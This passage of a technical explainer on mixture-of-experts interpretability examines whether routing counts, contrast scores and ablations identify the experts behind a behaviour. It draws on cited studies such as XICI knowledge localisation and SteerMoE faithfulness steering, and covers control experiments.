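A high count on target data may reflect the topic of the text, for example, rather than the behaviour. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports routing on 500,000 tokens each of Wikipedia text and code in a model with 35 billion parameters. The 64 most-used experts in a layer overlapped by an average of 16.4 per cent between the two kinds of text, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. The difference in routing was larger in deeper layers. A researcher who used conversations about programming to look for the experts behind apologies would probably find many experts for code.

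Individual words also affect which experts the router selects. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) emphasise in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that the router multiplies the token's vector by a fixed matrix, so tokens with similar vectors get similar scores. In early layers the vector mostly reflects which token it is, and in later layers the context has more influence. In their test on gpt-oss-20b, the first layer selected largely the same experts for the word "apple" in an everyday context and in a programming context, and the selections overlapped less in later layers.

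*Self-Routing* (2026) lists the 20 tokens that each expert processes most often in a model with an unusual kind of router. From the middle layers onwards, many of the lists consist of punctuation, function words such as prepositions, or numbers. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) reports that some experts in the first layer of OLMoE respond most strongly to very common words such as "the" and "this", and others to rarer tokens such as "erry". If the target data consist of questions and the comparison data don't, an expert that processes question marks will be used more on the target data, whatever the behaviour is.

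But vocabulary doesn't fully explain the differences between domains. Zhou and colleagues compared domains using only tokens that occur in all of them, and the sets of top neurons still differed substantially.

Task format has an equally clear effect on which neurons are selected. Zhou and colleagues selected top neurons separately for multiple-choice and written-answer tasks, with the content or language held constant. Two multiple-choice samples shared 67 per cent of their top neurons and two written-answer samples shared 61 per cent, but samples in different formats shared only 35 per cent. A fixed prompt template can have a similar effect. If 40 of the 60 tokens in every prompt come from the template, so does two thirds of the count, so it makes sense to leave those tokens out.

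It also matters whether the count covers the prompt or the answer. Wang and colleagues found that unrelated prompts could use nearly the same experts while the model processed them, but that routing diverged once the model began generating answers. For a behaviour that appears in the answer, prompt-token counts may be a poor substitute for answer-token counts.

Training also influences how often each expert is used. Without correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, and the others learn little, so developers usually add a load-balancing loss, which penalises uneven use. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) describes a method that comes close to perfect balance without such a penalty. If a layer has 128 experts with 8 active, perfect balance would give every expert a routing frequency of 0.0625 on the training data, regardless of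 how useful it was.

Wang and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that the penalty also changes what the router responds to. Suppose each token's vector is h = μ + ξ, where μ is common to all tokens and ξ varies. To keep the load even, μ must add nearly the same amount to every expert's score. Adding the same number to every score changes neither the softmax nor the selection, so whatever the tokens have in common has almost no effect on routing. The routers in later layers of gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with the penalty, partly showed this effect, while Trinity-Mini, which was trained without the penalty, showed no sign of it. Routing counts may therefore reveal little about a behaviour that depends on a property shared by all the text.

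The effect of balancing also depends on the batch, the set of texts that the model processes between updates of its weights. A small batch may contain only a few topics, and spreading its tokens evenly then sends one topic to many experts. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) give this as one reason experts rarely correspond to a single subject in *RouterInterp*. Consistent with this, *Demons in the Detail* (2025) reports more visible specialisation when the balancing covers the global batch instead of small parts of it.

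Lasy and colleagues also measured how varied the features that predict an expert's selection are. For each expert, they took the 20 internal features that best predicted its selection and sorted them by meaning among about 50 groups. An expert devoted to one subject would have all 20 features in one group, while random assignment would spread them over about 16.6 groups. On average, the features fell into 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. The router may therefore select an expert often on the target data because of any of several unrelated features.

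Subtracting each expert's score on ordinary text removes some of these influences if the ordinary text resembles the target data in topic and format.

### Being selected and being useful

Even a count that reflects only the behaviour measures the router's choices, and those choices can be poor. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, using Qwen3-30B-A3B's own correct solutions to difficult mathematics problems. At each token, they replaced the router's 8 chosen experts in the final MoE layer with each of 32 alternative sets of 8, and recorded the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. They sampled these sets from the 32 highest-scoring experts, favouring those with higher scores.

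The choice hardly mattered on easy tokens. About 7 per cent of tokens were hard, meaning that the alternatives gave the actual next token an average probability of 50 per cent or less. On these hard tokens, the router's selection was the best of the 33 only 0.8 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a random pick. The actual next token had an average probability of 40.2 per cent with the router's selection and 60.6 per cent with the best one.

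The comparison is somewhat harsh on the router, because it identifies the best selection using the next token, which the router doesn't have. Even so, the router came first less often than chance. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to training. The loss depends only on the experts that ran, so the router gets no signal about how well an unselected expert would have done. Load balancing doesn't help, because it depends only on overall usage.

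### An audit of four statistics

Engmann and colleagues tested whether four statistics of an expert predict the effect of removing it: routing frequency, mean gate weight when selected, activation norm, and the standard deviation of the activation. They used OLMoE-1B-7B (64 experts per layer, 8 active), Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B (60 routed experts, 4 active) and DeepSeek-V2-Lite (64 routed experts, 6 active), excluding shared experts. They give no formula for the activation norm, so it could be a sum like EAN or an average like MAN.

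They computed the statistics over a whole corpus, then ran the following test:

1. Choose a token position in WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and list the routed experts active there.
2. Rank those experts by one of the statistics.
3. Set the output of the highest-ranked expert to zero at that position and record how much the loss on the next token rises.
4. Do the same for the lowest-ranked expert instead.
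5. Subtract the second rise from the first.

If the statistic is a good guide, the difference should be positive on average. The test was repeated at 200 positions for each statistic, at five layers in each model, which makes 60 cells, each a combination of statistic, layer and model. The result reported for each cell is Cohen's d, the average difference divided by its standard deviation.

With 60 tests, a few will look significant by chance. Engmann and colleagues therefore required a p-value below 0.0025 (0.05 divided by the 20 cells in each model) and agreement from a Wilcoxon test, which doesn't assume a normal distribution. None of the 60 cells passed, and d was below 0.23 in all of them.

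As a control, they repeated the procedure using the gate weight at the token under study instead of a corpus-wide statistic. The gate weight passed in one cell out of 15, the last layer of OLMoE, with d = 0.231 and a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.09 to 0.37. They conclude that the test was sensitive enough to find an effect and that the corpus-wide statistics have no reliable effect.

The control doesn't strongly support that conclusion. In the last layer of Qwen1.5-MoE, the standard deviation of the activation had almost the same result as the control, with a d of 0.222 and an interval of 0.08 to 0.36. Engmann and colleagues rejected this cell because its Wilcoxon p-value was 0.036, but the successful control's p-value of 0.019 also misses the corrected threshold of 0.01 for control cells. Both results would pass the Wilcoxon test at the ordinary threshold of 0.05 and fail it at their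 corrected thresholds.

The intervals are also wide, about 0.14 on either side of the estimate. With 200 positions, a cell needed a d of about 0.22 to pass. If the true effect were 0.1, only about one cell in twenty would pass.

It is more informative to look at all the cells together:

| Statistic | Cells with positive d (of 15) | Average d | Largest d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing frequency | 10 | 0.03 | 0.163 |
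| Mean gate weight when selected | 8 | 0.01 | 0.129 |
| Activation norm | 14 | 0.06 | 0.157 |
| Standard deviation of activation | 12 | 0.06 | 0.222 |
| Gate weight at the token (control) | 13 | 0.08 | 0.231 |

Engmann and colleagues describe the signs as inconsistent, as expected if there were no effect. That seems right for the two pure routing statistics. But the sign for the activation norm is positive in 14 of 15 cells, which would happen by chance about once in 2,000 tries if the cells were independent. Although they may not be fully independent, a weak effect seems more likely than none. The activation norm also does nearly as well as the control.

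An effect this weak is still of little practical use. If the differences were normally distributed, a d of 0.06 would mean that the higher-ranked expert mattered more at 52 or 53 per cent of tokens, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

### Redundancy within a layer

The results are weak partly because, for most tokens, no single expert matters much. In OLMoE, Engmann and colleagues removed the active experts at a token one after another, starting with the highest gate weight, and averaged the rise in loss over 500 positions. They did this in six of the 16 layers, one layer at a time.

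| Layer (counting from 0) | Rise in loss, 1 of 8 removed | Rise in loss, 7 of 8 removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009 | 0.028 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.068 |
| 7 | 0.009 | 0.020 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.070 |
| 9 | 0.029 | 0.083 |
| 15 | 0.082 | 0.431 |

A rise of 0.083 means that the geometric mean probability of the correct token falls by about 8 per cent. Layers 0 to 9 can therefore lose seven of their eight active experts with little harm on average, and hardly any score could reliably pick out the important expert there. Removing one expert from the last layer does about as much damage as removing seven from layer 9.

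The rise in loss varied widely between positions. With seven experts removed, the median rise was below 0.02 even in the last layer. But at the worst 5 per cent of positions in that layer, the loss rose by at least 2.6, so the probability of the correct token fell to a fourteenth or less of its normal value. A behaviour that depends on such positions could need particular experts even if they seem dispensable on average over ordinary text.

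Engmann and colleagues suggest that pruning methods succeed because this redundancy makes the choice of score nearly irrelevant. The experiment is too narrow to establish this, because it removed experts from one layer at one position, while pruning removes them from every layer at once. When Liu and colleagues pruned a quarter of the experts this way, the choice of score greatly affected the results.

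In a second analysis, Engmann and colleagues compared the gate weight of each of the 60 routed experts in a layer of Qwen1.5-MoE with the change in the layer's output when that expert was removed. The rank correlation was between 0.56 and 0.74 in all five layers. The correlation between the size of that change and a measure of its effect on the logits was weaker, at 0.08 in the first layer and between 0.28 and 0.39 in the others. In OLMoE, this second correlation became strong only in the last layer. So the router gives more weight to experts that change the layer's output more, as the results of Liu and colleagues would suggest, but much of that change has little effect on the prediction.

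The audit's scope is narrower than its headline might suggest. It used the loss on individual tokens of ordinary text and took its statistics from the same kind of text, so it doesn't test whether a high count on examples of a chosen behaviour identifies the experts responsible for that behaviour. It also compared only experts that were active at the same token, so it didn't test the difference between active and inactive experts, which is the main thing a routing count records. Engmann and colleagues leave open whether the statistics work better in models with fewer, larger experts, such as Mixtral.

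Results on chosen prompts can look quite different. In the earlier "brain" example from *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, removing only the expert with the highest gate weight in its layer cut the word's probability by three quarters. The example comes from the layer and prompt with the largest reported effect, in a small model with a special router, so it doesn't show how large the effect usually is.

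### The case for counting

The strongest practical argument for these statistics is that they are quick to compute. *AIMER* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that computing REAP scores on 4.2 million tokens took between 0.75 and 2.96 hours for models with 7 to 47 billion parameters. A discovery set of 500 prompts with 100 tokens each is about an eightieth of that size, so it should take between half a minute and a little over two minutes. AIMER's own score takes about two seconds or less because it uses only the experts' weights, but without data it can't distinguish one behaviour from another.

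The counts also show where a model processes a given kind of input. For each domain, Zhou and colleagues identified the experts that held a disproportionate share of the neurons important only for that domain. On new documents, those experts received a larger share of the selections in their own domain than in the others, with a difference of 4 to 26 percentage points across models. Across all experts, the median correlation between holding a domain's neurons and being selected more often in that domain ranged from 0.37 to 0.67, depending on the model.

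Part of this agreement is automatic, because a neuron's score is higher when the router selects its expert more often. Zhou and colleagues therefore divided each score by the number of tokens its expert had processed. The correlations fell to between 0.16 and 0.38 but stayed positive in all six models. Routing counts thus give some real information about which experts do domain-specific work, but not enough to replace a direct test.

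Usage may matter more for retraining an expert, because the expert gets a training signal only from the tokens it processes.

The safest use of routing counts is to exclude from ablation the experts that the router never selects on the target data. A low count isn't enough reason to exclude an expert, because a cut-off at a routing frequency of 0.05 would discard expert B from the first example, which has the larger effect on the layer's output when active. Even an expert with a count of zero may become important after an edit, if the router starts to select it in place of one that the researcher has removed.

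## Subtracting what normal data would give

Some components matter for almost everything a model does, so they also matter for the behaviour under study. If an expert helps the model write grammatical sentences, the router will probably select it on any text, and removing it will damage recipes and legal advice alike. The expert will therefore rank near the top on all three scores. Researchers usually correct for this by computing the same score on target data, which trigger the behaviour, and on normal data, which don't, then looking for components whose scores differ.

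In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) show how much rankings can overlap without such a correction. They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, into nine domains. For each domain, they ranked the experts in every layer by average router weight, a measure close to gate mass. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the top eight experts for two different domains had an average Jaccard similarity (shared members divided by all distinct members) of 0.87, so about seven of the eight were the same. Two random sets of eight would share an average of 0.5 experts.

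Some of this overlap may come from the format, because the routing was recorded at the last token of each question, which may be much the same in every multiple-choice prompt. Overlap can be far lower when the texts are less similar. In the 35-billion-parameter model from the previous section, the most-used experts for Wikipedia and for code overlapped less than expected by chance.

### A contrast score for four experts

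The simplest correction is a weighted difference:

contrast score = score on target data − λ × score on normal data.

With λ = 0 this is the raw score, and a larger λ penalises general use more heavily. Suppose that a layer has four experts with the following gate masses:

| Expert | Target data | Normal data | Contrast score, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
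| C | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.22 | −0.06 |

Suppose also that removing each expert raises the loss by these amounts:

| Expert | Target data | Normal data | Contrast score, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.325 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.06 |

Expert A ranks first on target data by both gate mass and ablation, but its scores on normal data are about as high. After subtracting the normal-data scores with λ = 0.5, expert B ranks first by gate mass and expert C by ablation.

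The result depends on λ. By gate mass, A and B tie when

0.45 − 0.50λ = 0.30 − 0.10λ,

which gives λ = 0.375. Below that value A ranks first, and above it B does. By ablation, A and C tie at λ = 0.33.

No positive λ would rank C above B by gate mass, because C has less gate mass than B on target data and more on normal data. Yet removing C damages the behaviour three times as much as removing B. The contrast removes general use from the score, but the score still measures how much an expert is used, not how much it influences the behaviour. The router gives C about the same weight on both kinds of data, but C's output depends on the token, and what it adds on target data may be much harder to replace. B may be adding something that other experts also supply.

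In *Routes of Reasoning*, Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026) divided the written reasoning of Qwen3-30B-A3B into short segments and used a language model to label each as one of six behaviours, such as planning the next step or reflecting on earlier work. For each behaviour, they looked for experts that the router selected more often than in the same dataset overall. On 100 mathematics problems, switching off 200 experts associated with planning made the reasoning 22 per cent shorter. Switching off the experts associated with reflection, the natural choice for someone who wants a model to stop re-checking its answers, made it 5 per cent longer. Their explanation is that each new round of checking begins with a plan, so the rounds continue as long as planning is intact.

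With ablation scores, setting λ to 0.5 counts a rise of 1 in the loss on normal data as much as a rise of 0.5 in the loss on target data. This only makes sense if both losses are on the same scale. If the researcher sums the target loss over a 50-token answer but averages the normal loss per token, λ = 0.5 has the same effect as λ = 0.01 would have if both were averaged per token, and A ranks first again.

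Negative scores on normal data can also distort the ranking. Suppose removing a fifth expert raises the loss by 0.10 on target data and lowers it by 0.80 on normal data. Its contrast score is 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.50, which is higher than C's, although the expert hardly affects the behaviour. Treating negative normal scores as zero avoids this.

A researcher can instead replace λ with a limit on the damage to normal performance. Among the experts whose removal raises the normal loss by at most 0.2, C has the largest effect on the behaviour. If the limit is 0.6, A has the largest effect. A limit is often easier to justify than a value of λ, because it is the most damage the researcher will accept.

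### Ratios, exclusions, tests and pairs

The ratio score is the target score divided by the normal score. In the example, it has the same winners as the contrast score, B by gate mass (3.0) and C by ablation (4.5). It needs no λ, and its ranking doesn't change if all the target scores or all the normal scores are multiplied by a positive constant.

Ratios are misleading when normal use is near zero. *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) compares an expert that goes from 1 selection to 50 with one that goes from 10,000 to 50,000. If both datasets contain 100,000 tokens, the first expert's use grows fiftyfold, but its routing frequency rises by only 0.0005, which could easily be noise. The second expert's use grows fivefold, and its routing frequency rises by 0.4.

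They also tried both kinds of score in practice. The aim was to make Qwen3-30B-A3B answer questions from a supplied text even when the text contradicted what the model had learned. They switched off the experts with the strongest association with answering from memory, selected either by the difference in routing frequency or by the log-odds ratio, ln[p₁/(1 − p₁)] − ln[p₂/(1 − p₂)], where p₁ and p₂ are the two routing frequencies. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the text:

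| Experts switched off | 0 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by difference | 81 | 86 | 93 | 97 | 97 |
| Selected by log-odds ratio | 81 | 84 | 84 | 82 | 78 |

The difference worked much better in this one test on one model. But it also tends to select more heavily used experts, and switching those off changes more of the computation, which may explain part of its advantage.

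Adding a small constant to both routing frequencies makes their ratio more stable. With a constant of 0.001, the fiftyfold increase above becomes a ratio of 1.5, while the fivefold increase stays at 5.0. Taking the difference between the frequencies can instead underrate experts that are rarely selected. An expert that the router selects for one target token in a hundred, and never on normal data, scores only 0.01, even if it's decisive for that token.

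A researcher can also exclude every component that ranks high on normal data and then rank the rest by their raw scores. This method is easy to explain, but the result depends on the cut-off. In the four-expert example, excluding the top expert on normal data removes A, as intended. Excluding the top three by gate mass also removes D and C, and so loses the expert with the largest specific effect.

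Statistical tests account for how much a component's scores vary from prompt to prompt. The Mann–Whitney test, for example, ranks the prompts by score and checks whether target prompts tend to rank higher than normal ones. A very small difference can pass these tests if it's consistent enough. An expert whose gate mass rises from 0.010 on normal data to 0.011 on target data, with a standard deviation of 0.0005, has a Cohen's d of 2. An expert that rises from 0.10 to 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.2, has a d of only 1. It therefore makes sense to require a minimum difference as well.

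At a threshold of p = 0.05, about 307 of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B would pass such a test by luck. If the groups are very small, no expert can pass. For example, when the test compares one target prompt with 11 normal ones, the target prompt has a 1 in 12 chance of ranking first by luck, so p can't fall below 0.083.

Shuffling the labels shows how much of a result noise could produce. Wang and colleagues did this for the reasoning behaviours. For each of six datasets, they listed the ten experts in one layer most associated with each behaviour. Lists for the same behaviour in different datasets had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.20 when they shuffled the behaviour labels within each piece of reasoning. Lists of experts chosen at random would have a similarity of about 0.04. The shuffled lists probably overlap more than this partly because the routing frequencies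 of busy experts fluctuate more, which puts the same experts at the top of a list of differences even when the labels are meaningless.

Matched pairs reduce such noise. Each target prompt has a partner that differs only in the behaviour or in whatever brings it about. Let T and N be a component's scores on the two prompts of a pair. Then

Var(T − λN) = Var(T) + λ² Var(N) − 2λ Cov(T, N).

If both scores have a standard deviation of 0.10 and a correlation of 0.8 within pairs, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.063 when λ = 1. With unrelated prompts it would be 0.141, so the researcher would need five times as many for the same precision. But any unintended difference within the pairs is also consistent, so it looks like an effect of the behaviour. If every target prompt is longer than its partner, experts that respond to length will score highly, and adding more pairs won't help.

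### Choosing the normal data

Normal data can be text on the same topic without the behaviour, or general text on all sorts of topics. Suppose that a researcher wants to find the experts behind hedging, meaning phrases such as "this may indicate", and that the target data are hedged answers to medical questions. Expert M handles medical vocabulary, expert H handles hedging and expert G handles subordinate clauses. Their routing frequencies might look like this:

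| Expert | Hedged medical answers | Plain medical answers | General text | Hedged minus plain | Hedged minus general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| H | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| G | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.05 |

If the baseline is general text, expert M appears to be the main expert for hedging, because the hedged medical answers differ from the baseline in topic as well as behaviour. M's score drops to zero when the baseline is plain medical answers, which share the topic. Expert G then ranks first because hedged sentences contain more subordinate clauses, but G is used even more on general text. Only expert H scores well against both baselines.

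Averaging the two kinds of normal data would put M first again, at 0.14. Ranking the experts by the smaller of their two differences puts H first at 0.08, ahead of M at 0 and G at −0.05. If only one comparison is possible, text on the same topic is better for explaining a behaviour, and general text is better for checking that an edit won't damage other behaviours.

Topic is an especially serious problem for routing statistics. *THESIS-MoE* (2026), a paper on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), cites an earlier finding that topic influences routing in aligned models more than behaviour does. In its own tests, intervening on routing removed only part of the sycophancy and damaged what the model was supposed to retain.

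Even when the topic is held constant, the wording may differ, so Expert H could be responding to the word "may" rather than to the decision to hedge. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested sparse autoencoder features for this problem. They ranked the features by Cohen's d between reasoning text and other text, and kept the top 100 in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activated each feature, such as three single words or one three-word phrase, into text that contained no reasoning. Depending on the combination, 45 to 90 per cent of the supposed reasoning features became active.

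These percentages are somewhat inflated, because Ma and colleagues tried several ways of inserting the words and classified each feature by the strongest effect. For the remaining features, they had a language model write counterexamples: non-reasoning text that activated the feature, and paraphrases of reasoning text that didn't. None of the features met all their criteria for representing reasoning. Inserting words is a quick test that would work equally well for experts or neurons.

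Wording doesn't explain every such association. For the reasoning behaviours, Wang and colleagues selected ten experts on one dataset and used them to identify segments with the same behaviour in another. In one layer, a segment with the behaviour ranked above one without it 77 per cent of the time. When they ignored the first five tokens of each segment, where phrases like "Wait" and "Let me" usually occur, the figure fell only to 72 or 73 per cent. Words typical of the behaviour could still contribute later in a segment.

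### Facts that a model recalls in only some languages

One way to keep the topic constant is to ask the same question many times and compare the runs the model gets right with those it gets wrong. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, do this by translating the question. Their method, XICI, uses facts that a model can recall in some languages but not others. They applied it to Qwen3-30B-A3B and to GLM-4.5-Air, which has 5,760 routed experts, with questions in 12, 31 or 42 languages depending on the dataset.

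For each question, the method works as follows:

1. Ask the question in every language, and sort the languages by whether the answer is right.
2. Compute each expert's gate mass in each language, over the question and the answer together.
3. Subtract the expert's average gate mass over all questions in that language, so that an expert for Romanian doesn't stand out merely because the question is in Romanian.
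4. Discard the first and last few layers, where routing depends heavily on the language. Also discard about 5 per cent of experts as generalists, namely those that are among the top 1 per cent by weight for more than 5 per cent of the questions.
5. Keep the experts with higher scores in the languages with right answers, according to a one-sided Mann–Whitney test at p = 0.05.
6. Require the medians of the two groups to differ by at least 0.01 in GLM or 0.005 in Qwen3, and keep at most 25 experts.

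This method combines most of the corrections described above. To check the selection, Bandarkar and colleagues disabled all the selected experts at once, let the router choose replacements, and asked the question again in every language.

| | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with both right and wrong answers | 482 | 419 |
| Questions for which the method selected any experts | 381 | 325 |
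| Average number of experts selected | 20.4 | 16.7 |
| Right answers lost without these experts | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Right answers lost without experts selected for another question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Right answers lost without the same number of random experts | 5.0% | 4.4% |

Removing about 0.3 per cent of the experts made the models fail between a third and a half of the questions they had previously answered correctly. Removing experts selected for a different question did little more damage than removing random ones, so the method was evidently not just finding experts that help with every question. Removing the experts selected for the question itself also corrected between 3 and 4 per cent of wrong answers, more than the usual run-to-run variation of about 2 per cent.

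The comparison does not rule out other explanations. Neither baseline controls for how heavily the model uses each expert on the question. A fairer baseline would remove experts that the model uses just as heavily but that failed the statistical test. The gate mass also includes the answer's tokens, which differ systematically between right and wrong answers. Some of the selected experts may therefore only help write "Homo habilis" after the model has recalled it. Counting only the question's tokens would help separate recall from writing.

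More than half of the right answers stayed right, so the selected experts were often not necessary. They were not sufficient either, since a few simple attempts to raise their router scores in the languages with wrong answers didn't help. Bandarkar and colleagues suggest that the experts can't retrieve a fact if earlier layers haven't supplied the features they need.

Translation was more effective than rewording. With each question in 31 languages, the method selected experts for 125 questions in GLM, and removing them eliminated 50.1 per cent of the right answers. With 11 English versions of each question instead, the figures were 47 questions and 34.5 per cent. The model was more consistent across paraphrases, and there were fewer runs to compare. This kind of contrast works only if the model sometimes fails, so it can't be applied to a fact that the model knows in every language. Such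 facts may well be stored more redundantly than the ones in the study.

### Faithfulness to a supplied document

Fayyaz and colleagues use a simpler contrast. Their method, SteerMoE, takes pairs of prompts, counts how often the router selects each expert, and subtracts:

Δ = routing frequency on the first prompts − routing frequency on the second prompts.

This is a contrast score with λ = 1. The prompts for finding the experts involved in answering from a document use questions from SQuAD, a collection of Wikipedia passages with questions about them. The first prompt in each pair contains the passage and the question, and the second contains only the question. Expert selections are counted only on the question's tokens, which are the same in both prompts, so the words of the passage don't affect the counts directly.

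Δ is positive if the router selects the expert more often when the document is present, and negative if it does so more often when the model has to rely on memory. To make a model more faithful to documents, the researchers prevented the router from selecting the experts with the most negative values at every token, and in some models also forced it to select a few with the most positive values.

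They tested six models on five sets of questions in which a faithful answer might differ from what the model remembers. In some, the document contained altered facts, such as the claim that Google developed the iPod. In others, it lacked the answer, so the right response was "unanswerable", or several documents contradicted one another. A sixth set, MCTest, contained ordinary reading questions as a control. For three of the models, accuracy changed as follows (in per cent):

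| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPT-OSS-120B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory documents | 28 → 45 | 74 → 88 | 52 → 55 |
| Answer missing from document | 47 → 59 | 37 → 43 | 49 → 28 |
| Altered facts, FaithEval | 52 → 57 | 35 → 42 | 64 → 68 |
| Altered facts, CF-TriviaQA | 81 → 85 | 52 → 64 | 71 → 79 |
| Altered facts, MQuAKE | 81 → 97 | 83 → 97 | 47 → 74 |
| Control, MCTest | 95 → 95 | 95 → 98 | 95 → 88 |
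| Experts forced on | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Experts barred | 500 of 6,144 | 100 of 4,608 | 100 of 256 |

Across all six models, accuracy rose in 25 of the 30 faithfulness comparisons and fell in four. The experts selected on SQuAD therefore affect faithfulness on other datasets too. On the control questions, accuracy fell by 1 to 7 points in four of the six models. Mixtral had the largest drop, and also lost 21 points on questions whose answer was missing. That's not surprising, since the intervention barred 39 per cent of its experts.

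The prompts in each pair differ in whether they include a document, which isn't quite the same as whether the model uses it. Adding a passage before the question moves the question later in the prompt and gives the model more text to attend to. Some experts may respond to these changes whether or not the model uses the passage. An irrelevant passage of the same length in the second prompt would control for this. A researcher could also follow the logic of XICI by giving every prompt a document with an altered fact and comparing runs where the model followed the document with runs where it didn't.

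### When the behaviour needs a shared component

All these corrections can hide a component that is essential to both the behaviour and ordinary tasks. In the four-expert example, removing A raises the loss on target data by 0.60, more than removing any other expert. With λ = 0.5, a researcher would choose C and might wrongly conclude that A has little to do with the behaviour.

Bandarkar and colleagues found some evidence of this when they varied the number of generalists they discarded. When they discarded fewer, removing the selected experts reduced accuracy more, so some of the generalists did contribute to answering. But removing experts selected for other questions also reduced accuracy more, because the generalists contributed to questions of every kind.

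Whether this is a problem depends on what the selection is for. An explanation of how the model produces the behaviour has to include A, so it makes sense to report the raw score alongside the contrast score. A would then appear as a general component that the behaviour requires, and C as a more specific one. If the goal is to remove the behaviour, C is the better choice despite its smaller effect, because removing A would raise the loss on normal data by 0.55, almost as much as on target data.

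Sometimes no component has a good contrast score. Without C, the researcher would have to choose between deleting A, which damages everything, and deleting B, which hardly affects the behaviour. Scoring the neurons inside A separately may then help. Lasy and colleagues found that the router may select one expert for many unrelated reasons, so an expert that seems general may consist of many specific parts, and some of its neurons could matter only for the behaviour. If the neurons all matter for normal data too, deleting components is the wrong kind of edit, and the researcher will need to retrain A's weights on the target data while penalising any change on normal data.

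## Testing a selection against controls and known answers

Every ranking has components at the top, even if none of them is involved in the behaviour. To check a selection, researchers can compare its effect with that of control components. They can also test the scoring method on a model where they already know which components are responsible.

### Controls and the mistakes they prevent

| Check | Mistake it prevents |
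|---|---|
| Measure the effect on held-out inputs | Trusting components that scored highly by luck |
| Remove random sets of the same size | Thinking these components matter when removing any others would do as much damage |
| Remove sets matched by layer, routing frequency and output size | Crediting the score with finding the behaviour when it only found busy components |
| Test other components active on the same input | Thinking one component is special when any active one would do |
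| Patch in the component's output from an unrelated input | Thinking it carries a particular fact when any of its outputs would help |
| Repeat the selection on resampled data | Treating one of several possible selections as the only one |
| Correct for the number of comparisons | Reporting the luckiest of many tests as a finding |
| Repeat the scoring with randomised weights | Thinking the ranking reflects what the model learned when it reflects the input or the architecture |

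Random sets are a weak control in an MoE model because most of their experts are inactive at any given token. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of 128 experts per layer, so the average routing frequency is 0.0625, and on average only 1.25 of 20 random experts are active at each token. If 20 selected experts each have a routing frequency of 0.5 on the target data, an average of 10 are active. Removing the selected experts would therefore do about eight times as much damage as removing the random ones, even if all active experts were equally useful.

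A fairer control replaces each selected expert with another from the same layer that has a similar routing frequency on the target data and adds updates of a similar size. The results might look like this:

| 20 experts removed | Fall in the metric |
|---|---|
| Selected | 1.20 |
| Random | 0.10 |
| Matched by layer | 0.20 |
| Matched by layer and routing frequency | 0.75 |
| Matched by layer, routing frequency and output size | 0.95 |

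Ablating the selected experts lowers the metric by 1.20, which is 12 times the drop from ablating random experts but only about 1.3 times the drop from ablating the most closely matched ones. Most of the apparent effect therefore comes from how much the model uses the selected experts. But if an expert affects the behaviour because its output is large, matching on output size hides part of a real effect. Someone who only wants to switch the behaviour off may not care why the metric falls.

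Control inputs need to be chosen with similar care. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) studied text that the Pythia models can reproduce word for word. Some of these passages occur many times in the training data, so comparing them with ordinary text would confuse memorisation with repetition. The study therefore used two control groups of passages that the final model couldn't reproduce, one with up to five copies in the training data and one with more. It measured how closely the weight update from training on a passage lined up with the direction that most reduces the loss on that passage. Through most of the later training of Pythia-1B, this alignment was 0.3 to 0.4 for memorised passages with many copies, about 0.25 for memorised passages with few, and about 0.18 for both control groups. Repetition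 alone doesn't explain the difference, although each group had only 32 passages.

It's better to compare a selection with the whole spread of control sets than with their average. If b out of R control sets do at least as much damage as the selected one, then

p = (b + 1) / (R + 1).

With 19 control sets, p can't fall below 0.05. A researcher who repeats the test in all 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B should apply the Bonferroni correction and require p to be at most 0.05/48, or about 0.001, which takes at least 959 control sets per layer. This correction is stricter than a shortlist needs, because some false alarms are acceptable if exact tests follow. If a researcher tests all 6,144 experts at p < 0.001, about six will pass by chance, so if 100 pass, around 6 per cent of them are probably false alarms.

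The test that Adebayo and colleagues applied to saliency maps also works for component scores. The researcher replaces some of the weights with random numbers and recomputes the scores. The ranking should change, because the behaviour is gone. Routing statistics can fail this test because a router's choices on a fixed text don't depend on later layers. If every layer after layer 10 is randomised, the counts for the layer 10 router stay exactly the same, although the model now produces nonsense. Ablation and gradient scores do depend on the later layers. But passing the test is only weak evidence for a score, since a ranking can depend on the weights and still be wrong.

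### Faithfulness

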